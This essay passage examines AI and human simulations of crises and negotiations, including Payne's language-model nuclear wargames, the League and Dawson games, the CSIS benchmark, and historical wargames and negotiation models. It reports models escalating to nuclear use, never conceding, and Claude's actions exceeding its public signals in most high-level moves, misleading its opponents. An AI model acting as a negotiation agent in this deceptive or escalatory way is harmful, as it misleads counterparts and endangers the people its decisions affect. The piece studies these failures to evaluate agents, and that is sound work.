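Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, such as making symbolic gestures of restraint or proposing a ceasefire. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

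The rules of the game may explain much of it. Only territory counts, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player who concedes loses ground to any opponent who doesn't also concede and can't get anything else in exchange. Real crises usually leave room for a deal that both sides prefer to war, but a player who wants only to be ahead has no reason to look for one. The numbering is also debatable, because it treats pulling all forces back to where they started as less accommodating than a symbolic gesture. Most diplomats would probably rank these the other way round, and the models did pull back 45 times.

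The public signals also have limited value for negotiation. According to the paper's appendix, a player sees its opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the action the opponent actually took. A signal can therefore build or damage a reputation, but it can't work as an offer. Claude used its signals skilfully. When its actions were mild, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but when it took actions numbered between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signalled in 70 percent of cases. Diplodocus, the agent for Diplomacy without messages, similarly won an expert's trust with small favours before it attacked.

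### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline before the 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Won and lost, no deadline | Won and lost, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

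The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it usually stopped at moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents learned to take advantage of this restraint. With a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use or beyond in every game. In one game against Gemini with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out.

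The small number of games leaves a little room for luck. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split at least as favourable to open-ended games as Claude's would occur about 3 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one scenario with a deadline, players read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. However, he reports that GPT-5.2 still de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline. This points to the deadline rather than the instructions, but playing every scenario both with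 and without a deadline would give much better evidence.

### What happened in 95 percent of the games

Accounts of the study differ on what its best-known figure, 95 percent, measures. The title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, but the text quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of games. Payne's paper contains both figures, in different sections.

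The results suggest that both figures are right, because each works out at 20 of the 21 games. Both sides made nuclear signals in all but one game. At least one side reached the level of tactical use in all but one game too, and the exception was GPT-5.2's game against its own copy, which never got past signalling. The university's notice also says that tactical use was "less common" than threats, which is true if we count players instead of games. Of the 42 players, two per game, 41 made nuclear signals and 32 reached the level of tactical use.

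But "tactical nuclear use" means any action numbered 450 or higher, which includes two threats, one against the enemy's cities (850) and a final warning (950). Claude once chose 850 while explaining that this meant "staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents can also raise a lower-numbered threat to 450 or higher. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95 percent, but the published totals don't show how much lower. An all-out nuclear attack happened three times, and only one of the three, ordered by Gemini, was deliberate.

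### Off-ramps, until somebody had to win

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same escalation when they had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear strikes began only after the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

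They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, cause the escalation, but they say that three set-ups with a few runs each can't establish this. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the free choice of moves and the lack of set goals, and they don't know which one mattered. In their third game, the players could still write any move they liked, yet they used nuclear weapons, so freedom of choice doesn't prevent escalation by itself. This leaves open whether a list of mostly hostile options encourages models to escalate even when nobody has told them to win.

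Panda and Reddie (2026) argue instead, in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, that the models are repeating what they have read. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training text. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, has a similar suspicion. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, according to The Decoder, referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

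The training text can be at most part of the explanation, because it presumably stayed the same across League and Dawson's three games, and the players found a way out in two of them. But it may explain what happened once Red had to win. A model trained on a great deal of text about coercion and little about mediation might propose a nuclear threat before it proposes calling in a third country. A developer could test this by training two versions of one model, giving only one of them extra material on how crises and wars ended peacefully, and telling both to win the same dispute.

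If the objective is the cause, that is a problem for negotiation agents. A government would hardly send an agent into talks without instructions, and "settle this on our terms" is a normal thing for a minister to want. The calm games are therefore the least like an agent's likely use. Instructions had a similarly large effect in Diplomacy, where Duffy and colleagues made a small model win far more often by telling it to attack. An instruction that listed the outcomes the government wanted to avoid might lead to calmer play than one that named only the goal, but nobody seems to have tried this in League and Dawson's game.

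Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that models differ from people more fundamentally, because models look for the best output for a given goal, while people play for survival and balance their own interests against a general need for stability. In League and Dawson's first two games, however, models with no goal except their own did look for stability, which counts against the strongest version of this view.

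Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between models as wargames at all. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes serious wargames as a way for experts to explore the strategic implications of decisions, and Panda and Reddie consider the data valuable because they come from people. Games between models instead provide evidence about models. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to predict how human leaders will act, but it matters less here because a ministry would need to know how the model behaves before letting it negotiate.

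### One decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models without a game. Their benchmark is a fixed set of questions about what a state should do in 151 situations. Of these, 76 are crises, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers.

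In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did 58 percent of the time.

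Payne's 95 percent is much higher than these rates partly because each of his games contained about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of the games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from rivals who provoke each other, rules that reward the bolder side, and Payne's wider definition of use. A low rate in a test with single questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent would avoid nuclear use when it has to act for weeks against an opponent.

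Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) reports that models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Sentences stating that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect, changing the rate by no more than about 8 percentage points. For five of the eight models, the researchers couldn't distinguish that change from chance. The text of each scenario was identical apart from the country, but the benchmark can't show whether the gap between countries is a bias, because a weak state with few conventional forces might have better reasons to make nuclear threats.

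CSIS and Scale AI had previously built a benchmark on more general foreign policy decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, earlier tests of that sort showed that recommendations differ widely between models and depend on which state the model advises. But the direction of the effect of the assigned state varies between tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. The tasks and models were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a ministry that relied on the earlier result would have misjudged American nuclear threats in the later test.

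Models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, ranging from 25 percent for the least consistent model to 72 percent for the most consistent. This is a strict measure, since a model that gave its usual answer 84 percent of the time would be unanimous over five runs on only about 42 percent of questions. The researchers also used a setting that makes models vary their answers. Still, a minister who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is the model's usual one.

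Results on one kind of question did not carry over well to another. When Jensen and colleagues compared the models two at a time, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in crises, 10 in arms control, 5 in stopping another state's nuclear programme, and none in whether to seek nuclear weapons. The last three areas had only 25 scenarios each, so the test was less likely to detect differences there. But if the pattern is real, a ministry couldn't choose a model for arms control talks based on its behaviour in crises. Even the arms control questions covered only whether a state should cooperate, and left out the bargaining over what that cooperation would involve.

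The language of a prompt can also affect a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented nations compete for a resource called oranium, and only one has nuclear weapons. The researchers fixed the events of the first nine rounds, then had the model decide in round ten whether to launch. A launch would win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. They changed only the language of the prompt, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English.

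In the same experiment, several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from games, because the game framing can bring out choices that a model would not make, or at least would not discuss, if it treated the question as serious. Models do not always refuse outside games, however. They rarely refused Jensen and colleagues' questions, which asked for a recommendation.

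### From one game to a real crisis

With a new objective, League and Dawson's calm players became nuclear-armed aggressors, and deadlines, or the scenarios that came with them, reversed Payne's ranking. If changes this small can have such effects, a result from one game predicts little about a real crisis, where the objective, deadline, language, opponent and stakes may all differ at once. This applies to reassuring results as much as to frightening ones. For example, someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it too timid to be dangerous.

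Payne does, however, see striking parallels between the nuclear crises and an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other or take advantage. In nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when others exploited them, and Anthropic's adapted to their opponents. The nuclear crises involved newer models and a very different game, so developers may give their models tendencies that carry over. But GPT-5.2 resembled its cooperative predecessors only until it faced a deadline.

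League and Dawson reply that researchers can measure this sensitivity. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a fixed version of one model, varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a list, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. If escalation rises whenever players receive a goal, however they make their moves, the goal is the likely cause. If it rises only when they choose from a list, Payne's list explains more of the escalation.

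The method would extend to more factors with modest effort. Five features with two settings each, such as deadline or no deadline and English or Japanese, give 32 versions of a game, and a hundred runs of each would make 3,200 games. League and Dawson say that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours. The results would show what makes a particular model escalate, and somebody preparing an agent for talks could use them to decide which instructions to avoid. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had already begun measuring one part of this, how much a model's decisions change when researchers reword a prompt or run it again.

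Measuring how a model reacts to each feature is easier than checking whether it reacts as it would in reality. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer every time. Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, human players and historical cases. Optimal play exists only for games simple enough to solve, and human players in a wargame aren't facing a real war either. Historical cases also appear in models' training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

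Calibration should be easier for ordinary diplomacy than for nuclear war, because governments conclude trade and fisheries agreements every year. Researchers could give a model the opening positions from talks that ended after its training data was collected, so that the data didn't include the outcome, and compare its predictions and proposals with what the parties accepted. This would be a better test of realism than of bargaining skill, because the published agreement wouldn't reveal the worst terms each side would have accepted.

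Until somebody does this, the simulations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model launches a nuclear strike because its instructions tell it to settle a border dispute, its developers know the fault exists and can look for it under other conditions. They learn less from a run in which the model doesn't escalate, because it shows only that those particular conditions didn't trigger the fault.

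## The record of wargames and role-play with human players

Some crises that governments rehearsed with human players later happened, so those games can be compared with real events, which is not possible for simulated nuclear wars between language models. The records of those games are therefore evidence about transfer from a simulated conflict to a real one. Because the players were often experienced officials, the games also show which difficulties are unrelated to AI.

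### Vietnam in 1964

Early in 1964 Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the US State Department, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry. He expected its leaders to rein in the insurgency in South Vietnam because Ho Chi Minh "has an industrial complex to protect". Rostow was guessing at what bargaining theory calls North Vietnam's reservation point, the worst deal it would accept. Bombing would make the war worse for the North, which should then settle for less. How much less depends on how much it valued its factories. If it valued them at a tenth of what it hoped to gain by uniting the country, a threat to destroy them all would lower its reservation point by only a tenth of that gain.

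Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how a small group of intelligence officers, led by Robert Johnson of the State Department, spent about two weeks on the proposal to bomb North Vietnam. The group concluded that the North cared much more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and that bombing would not get it to negotiate.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the same idea to players between 6 and 9 April, in the wargame SIGMA I-64. The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 people. Ford, then a CIA officer, attended and remembers that some members of the American team firmly believed in air power. Their bombing did a lot of damage, but the North kept up its pressure on the South. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose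 prestige. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general Schneider later compared AI players to, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game.

More senior officials, including LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, played a second game in September. The umpires ruled that the American team had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's list, but men continued to infiltrate the South.

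*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes when a game had just shown that they didn't work. In October he sent three senior colleagues a long memorandum with four options, including an air offensive and a political settlement. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, it was not formally discussed until 7 November.

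Bundy, LeMay and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, dismissed the games. LeMay thought they gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotion. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reported that Robert Johnson believed the president had probably read them. Either way, sustained bombing began in March 1965.

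Even officials who accepted the result could disagree about how to act on it. Ball opposed bombing, while McCone, according to a former assistant whom Ford consulted, thought any bombing should be sudden and heavy instead of gradual. Robert Johnson told Kempster that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative", because they expected any negotiated solution to lead to an early communist takeover. In other words, they saw no bargaining range. Johnson's group had shown that one threat would probably fail, but it couldn't suggest a deal or strategy that would succeed.

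### How good was the forecast?

The SIGMA games deserve some of their reputation. The players who took North Vietnam's side rejected the bargain that Rostow expected, and so did the real government in Hanoi. But the game's agreement with the earlier study by Robert Johnson's group is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have reflected the same beliefs. The group had reported less than three weeks before the game, and intelligence officers sat on several of the game's teams.

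Hoover Institution (2024) credits the games with accurately predicting the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, but the order sending Marines came from the September game's opening scenario, which the staff wrote before anybody played. The scenario dated the order 26 February 1965, and the first Marines actually landed on 8 March. This shows that the staff knew the government's plans well, but it isn't evidence about simulated bargaining.

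The same game was wrong about China, ending with American forces confronting a Chinese division in Laos. In the real war, China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam but never fought the Americans on the ground. A later game in the series, SIGMA I-66, started from the premise that a hungry and weakened North Vietnam had agreed to scale down the war. North Vietnam did not do so, and anyone who had relied on that game to prepare for talks would have misjudged it as an opponent.

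LeMay's complaint is harder to judge. He wanted a short, overwhelming campaign, which the United States didn't try in 1965, so the war can't show whether the umpires were right about it. Umpires in this kind of game decide how much a bombed road reduces the flow of supplies, so playing again with the same umpires wouldn't settle the argument.

### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon ran a much larger game, Proud Prophet, to test its plans for a war with the Soviet Union under the stress of a crisis. According to Jones (2026), the game ran around the clock for 12 days with several hundred participants. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had suggested the game, directed the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, so hardly anyone knew they were involved.

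The game began with a biological attack on Bonn. When Soviet forces started to break through in Europe, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. NATO's planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, but the Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. The United States eventually launched a general nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the game.

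A limited nuclear strike is a costly signal in Fearon's sense. It signals both that the attacker is willing to use nuclear weapons and that it intends to stop, but the cost makes only the willingness credible. According to the official report on the game, signals that look clear to the sender are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game".

Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, wrote that it led Weinberger and Vessey to throw out many strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on a warning of attack. That would make Proud Prophet one of the few games known to have changed policy. But the evidence is thin, because the published version of the official report is heavily redacted and Jones relies mainly on Bracken, a magazine article, and an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and acted as Weinberger's stand-in. People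 who worked on a game have some reason to remember it as important.

The Soviet team consisted of American officials and analysts working from what the United States knew of Soviet war plans. They could show Weinberger how a limited strike might fail, but not what Soviet leaders would have done. AI agents that play a foreign government from what others have written about it have the same limitation.

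Bundy and LeMay played in the SIGMA series and remained unconvinced, so playing in a game does not always influence officials. A likelier explanation for Weinberger's different response is that he was still choosing among several competing strategies, whereas in 1964 the most powerful officials already had a policy to defend.

### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test new ideas about fighting quickly with better information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side, which represented a state in the Persian Gulf.

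The American side sent Van Riper an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. He concluded that his government could never accept it and that an attack was coming, so he struck first, as in Fearon's first-strike problem. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then launched missiles and swarms of small boats at the American fleet. In the simulation, the fleet lost more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

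The organisers then refloated the ships and continued. That decision is defensible, because thousands of live troops were waiting to practise and would not be available later. But the organisers also told Van Riper to switch on air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and barred him from attacking some of the arriving aircraft. He gave up his command partway through in protest. The American side won, and Joint Forces Command announced that the exercise had supported its ideas. It later acknowledged in its final report that the limits on the opposing side had scripted the outcome.

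The early defeat was probably the most useful result of the exercise, though the simulation's placement of the fleet close to shore may have contributed to it. An organisation that builds a negotiation agent and writes its tests would face the same temptation. If a simulated foreign minister walked out at the first offer, the developers could call this unrealistic and instruct the minister to stay.

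### Sam and Ivan

Wargames with human players are slow, and no team can replay a crisis without remembering the last attempt. In the early 1980s Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, supported a project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to address both problems. The project's RAND Strategy Assessment System could replace the human teams with programmed agents. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States, and a Green Agent for other countries, while a separate model simulated the fighting. People could still replace any of the agents.

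Paul Davis and his colleagues at RAND wrote several versions of the Soviet leadership, called Ivan, and of the American leadership, called Sam, because they did not claim to know how Soviet leaders thought. One Ivan might take risks and doubt NATO's resolve, while another was more cautious. Their rules were tables that an analyst could read and change without being a programmer. Before acting, an agent could run a smaller game to test a plan against its own model of the opponent. That model could be wrong, so an Ivan could start a war because it had misjudged Sam.

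An analyst could then run the same crisis many times, changing one assumption in each run. League and Dawson propose almost the same method for language models. RAND's agents had an advantage over language models, because an analyst who disliked a decision could find the rule that produced it. But an Ivan could do only what somebody at RAND had thought of, so it was unlikely to surprise anyone the way Van Riper surprised the American fleet.

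Military colleges and commands adopted the system, mostly for its model of the fighting, which RAND developed into a later combat model. The political agents fell out of use, and the end of the Soviet Union removed their main subject. The war they simulated never took place, so nobody could compare Ivan's choices with those of Soviet leaders. The agents also learned nothing from play, so they had no trained skill to transfer. Their rules were written hypotheses about two governments, and a foreign ministry might reasonably prefer such rules to an agent whose behaviour nobody can trace to a rule.

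### Which games people remember

The Pentagon ran some 40 to 50 political-military games in the 1960s. Few people outside the field could name one apart from SIGMA, which became famous because the Vietnam War went as badly as it had in the game. If each of fifty games had a one in five chance of resembling later events by luck, about ten would seem to have predicted them. To measure how well games forecast, a historian would need a complete list, with each result recorded before the real outcome was known, and secrecy makes that very difficult. In the Hoover Institution account, Schneider warns against judging a game by whether it predicted the future, and values games more for what they reveal about the players' reasoning.

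Players may also act differently because they have nothing real to lose. After SIGMA I-64, two CIA officers who had taken part complained to their director that American public and congressional opinion had been seriously underestimated in the game. In 1966 the umpires made a similar complaint about the American team. At least some of the credit the games get for foreseeing the protests at home belongs to critics who said what the players had left out. The players didn't have to win an election, and in Putnam's terms they neglected the bargaining at home.

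Low stakes don't necessarily make people reckless. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified American games from the early Cold War and found senior players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody would have died. Payne's language models showed much less restraint. The scenarios and rules differ too much for a direct comparison, but low stakes alone can't explain the models' behaviour.

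### Forecasting conflicts by acting them out

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of selective memory. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, disguised six real conflicts and asked people to predict each decision from a short list. The conflicts included a sit-in by artists who wanted government support, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and a nurses' pay claim. Some participants gave their opinion. Game theorists used whatever analysis they thought suitable. Others met and acted out the dispute as the parties until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast.

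In Green's earlier study of conflicts, forecasts based on opinion were right 28 percent of the time, game theorists' forecasts 37 percent, and forecasts from role-play 64 percent. A later study added two conflicts, one of them a water dispute between neighbouring states. The game theorists' accuracy fell to just over 30 percent, close to the rate expected from random guessing, while role-play stayed above 60 percent.

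To find out what made role-play work, Green and J. Scott Armstrong then had people imagine themselves in each party's position and predict the decision, without acting anything out (*Role Thinking*, 2011). Students were right 33 percent of the time and a more expert group 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. The improvement apparently comes from the exchange of offers and refusals, which is hard to follow in one's head.

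These figures call for caution, partly because the studies reuse a small set of conflicts, most of them disputes over pay or business. Green knew how each conflict had ended when he wrote the descriptions and the list of possible decisions, so he may have included the facts that turned out to matter. Officials in an unfolding crisis don't know which facts those are. The comparison with game theorists is also partly a comparison of people rather than methods, since the theorists worked alone from short descriptions and could not ask what the parties wanted. Finally, 60 percent accuracy on these questions still leaves a high error rate for a decision such as whether to bomb a country.

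Even so, the experiments are the best evidence that simulated bargaining can carry over to real decisions. They suggest that a ministry preparing for talks would learn more about what the other side will do by role-playing the talks than by asking an expert or a language model. AI players could make it practical to repeat the role-play a hundred times, but this would help only if those players concede and refuse about as people do, which Payne's models did not.

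### What negotiators learn from exercises

Diplomats have used simulations for training far longer than for forecasting. Training raises the human version of the question about transfer from games, which is whether a person who practises on an invented dispute later bargains better in a real one.

*New Approaches to International Negotiation and Mediation* (Sisk, 1999) collects several projects of this kind. In one, Daniel Druckman and Victor Robinson summarised research on negotiation in twelve short texts, which mid-career United Nations diplomats used in a three-day workshop. Working in small teams, the diplomats analysed a past negotiation (such as a 1977 agreement on Korean shoe exports), planned a way out of a deadlock, and designed a training exercise. They had three hours for each written report.

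Teams that had the texts wrote more subtle reports than teams without them. Three months later, most of the diplomats said they still thought about the ideas and used them. These results are encouraging, but the reports measured how well people applied concepts on paper, the follow-up relied on the diplomats' own accounts, and nobody examined the agreements they went on to negotiate. Graduate students on a three-week course applied the concepts more fully than the diplomats did. Druckman and Robinson take this as a sign that longer training works better, but the students may just have been more used to writing essays.

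Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Sarit Kraus measured bargaining outcomes in a simulation where Sikh separatists have hijacked an aircraft and players representing India, Pakistan and the hijackers try to end the crisis. Some players had a program that calculated how much each possible outcome was worth to them. These players scored higher in every role and reached agreement more often. Even one such player in a group raised the group's combined score, so the gains did not come only at the others' expense.

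Players who already knew something about international politics and negotiation were also much better at reaching a peaceful agreement. This is the closest result in the collection to a benefit from education. Pakistan, the natural mediator, sent India and the hijackers almost the same number of messages in games that ended in agreement, but in games that ended in violence it sent India three times as many as it sent the hijackers. Wilkenfeld and Kraus conclude that open channels to both sides helped bring about peace, though Pakistan may have stopped writing to hijackers who had already refused to talk.

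All the players were undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The program calculated the same kind of score that the researchers used to judge success, and players without it were more likely to say they were upholding principles. A government may care more about a principle, such as never paying for hostages, than about the points a simulation assigns to the outcome.

Some exercises are deliberately easier than real diplomacy. Marie Isabelle Chevrier's simulation of talks on biological weapons requires delegates to consult their foreign minister before changing position. The instructor plays the minister and should approve any reasonably justified change. According to Sisk's collection, a real minister would be less lenient, but students learn more this way. They practice finding compromises but get little practice working under instructions that rule those compromises out.

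Research on business negotiation shows that even a small change of subject can block transfer. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), management students read two cases that illustrated the same bargaining strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later face-to-face negotiation as students who read them separately. People who have seen a principle at work often fail to recognise a new situation that calls for it, unless something has prompted them to separate the principle from its setting. For a similar reason, an agent trained on many different bargaining tasks might have an advantage over one trained on a single game.

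That experiment still tested students in another exercise. To measure results on the job, a study could randomly assign half of a ministry's new negotiators to simulation training. After a year of real talks, counterparts in other governments would rate all the negotiators without knowing which ones had received the training. No such study of diplomats seems to exist. Foreign ministries keep using simulations because participants find them valuable. The participants may be right, but most of the published evidence is limited to classroom results.

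## The record of computer models in real negotiations

A few delegations have used computer models during negotiations. These decision-support tools calculated what a proposal would cost or achieve.

### What a seabed mine could afford to pay

Manganese nodules are lumps of ore on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, copper, nickel and cobalt. In the 1960s they looked like a vast reserve of metal, and many of them lay outside any state's waters. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) describes the dispute that followed. Industrialised states wanted their companies to have access to the nodules, while developing countries wanted a strong international authority to control mining on behalf of mankind. Delegates to the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea argued about this from 1974 to 1982.

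In 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, offered a compromise. A company would propose two mining sites, and the authority would choose one to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses. The company would mine the other site. A company knew far more than the authority about what lay on the seabed, but it had no reason to pair a good site with a bad one because it might be left with the bad one.

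The delegates still had to settle what companies would pay. In 1978 the conference gave this question to a negotiating group under Tommy Koh of Singapore. The group had little evidence to work from, because nobody had ever run a commercial seabed mine.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. D. Nyhart had built a computer model of a mine that did not exist. It covered exploration, mining ships, transport and processing, and estimated the costs and revenues in each year of the project. From these it calculated the project's rate of return, which is the *r* that solves

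*C*₀ + *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … = 0

Here *C*₀ is what the project earns minus what it spends in the starting year, *C*₁ is the same amount for the next year, and so on. Delegates could change a fee or a tax in the model and see how *r* changed.

The timing of a payment matters a great deal in this calculation. Suppose a company spends $500 million today and receives $1 billion in five years, a return of 14.9 percent a year. A fee of $60 million today would cut the return to 12.3 percent, but a fee of $100 million in year five would cut it only to 12.5 percent, so the company would rather pay the larger fee later. An authority that discounts future income at 8 percent a year would value the later fee at $68 million today, so it would also prefer that fee, as long as it trusted the mine to succeed.

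The real dispute was similar. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe it in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States proposed none. When the Indian delegate asked how the proposal would work out in the model, he learned that a company would owe the fee about five years before it earned anything, which would make mining almost impossible. He agreed to reconsider. The American delegates, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned from the model that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they also changed their position.

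Developing countries trusted the model even though it came from an American university programme with US government funding. It helped that the team had published its assumptions and belonged to no delegation. Quaker and Methodist groups also held informal seminars where delegates could question the modellers. The results also sometimes went against the American position, which was probably better evidence of independence than any assurance from MIT.

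The 1982 convention set an application fee of $500,000 and an annual fee of $1 million until production began. Once production began, a company could pay 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent afterwards. Alternatively, it could pay 2 percent at first, rising to 4 percent, plus a share of its mining profits that started at 35 percent and rose with its rate of return.

For a mine producing metals worth $250 million a year, the first option would initially cost $12.5 million a year, whatever the profit. The second would cost $8.5 million in a year with $10 million in mining profits and $15.5 million in a year with $30 million, if all profits fell in the lowest band. A company that feared bad years could choose to share its profits, and the authority would receive more if the mine did well.

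It is harder to say how much of this agreement the model brought about. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, write that it "helped to bring consensus", but Nyhart had led the project. Koh was an unusually able chairman, and his group might have found a compromise without the model. Still, according to the account of the initial fee, both sides changed their positions because of the model.

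### What the model could not settle

The United States rejected the convention in 1982, and other industrialised states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, also objected to its seabed terms. Nandan and colleagues blame this on a failure to resolve "fundamental philosophical and ideological issues" about how the seabed should be run. The provisions that required companies to transfer technology and states to subsidise the Enterprise were among the most troublesome. A better estimate of a mine's rate of return would not have resolved the objections to either requirement.

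In 1976 Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise and to accept provisions on sharing technology. By 1982 the economics of mining had changed, and Ronald Reagan's administration objected to much of what its predecessors had been willing to discuss. An adviser that had learned American preferences from Kissinger's speeches would by then have been badly wrong about them.

States revised the seabed terms in a 1994 agreement, after the Cold War had ended and more governments had come to favour markets. The agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and the subsidies, and gave the main interest groups on the authority's council a way to protect themselves. It also dropped the detailed scale of payments that Koh's group had worked out, and kept only general principles, such as fairness to both sides. The scale was the part of the bargain that the model had helped with most, and states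 dropped it even though nobody had shown that the calculations were wrong. The United States still did not join the convention.

The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has since had to renegotiate the payments, with help from another MIT model. MIT (2022) described the aim as finding the payment system that brings the most to mankind while leaving companies enough revenue to build and run a mine. MIT also listed open questions, including whether to charge a share of metal value, a share of profits, or both.

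A briefing from the International Seabed Authority (2022) shows how such a model can prevent a pointless argument. Raw nodules containing $100 worth of metals would sell for only about $42, so a royalty of 2 percent of the metals' value equals about 4.8 percent of the nodules' price. Without that conversion, a delegation asking for 2 percent and another offering 4.8 percent might not realise they meant the same payment.

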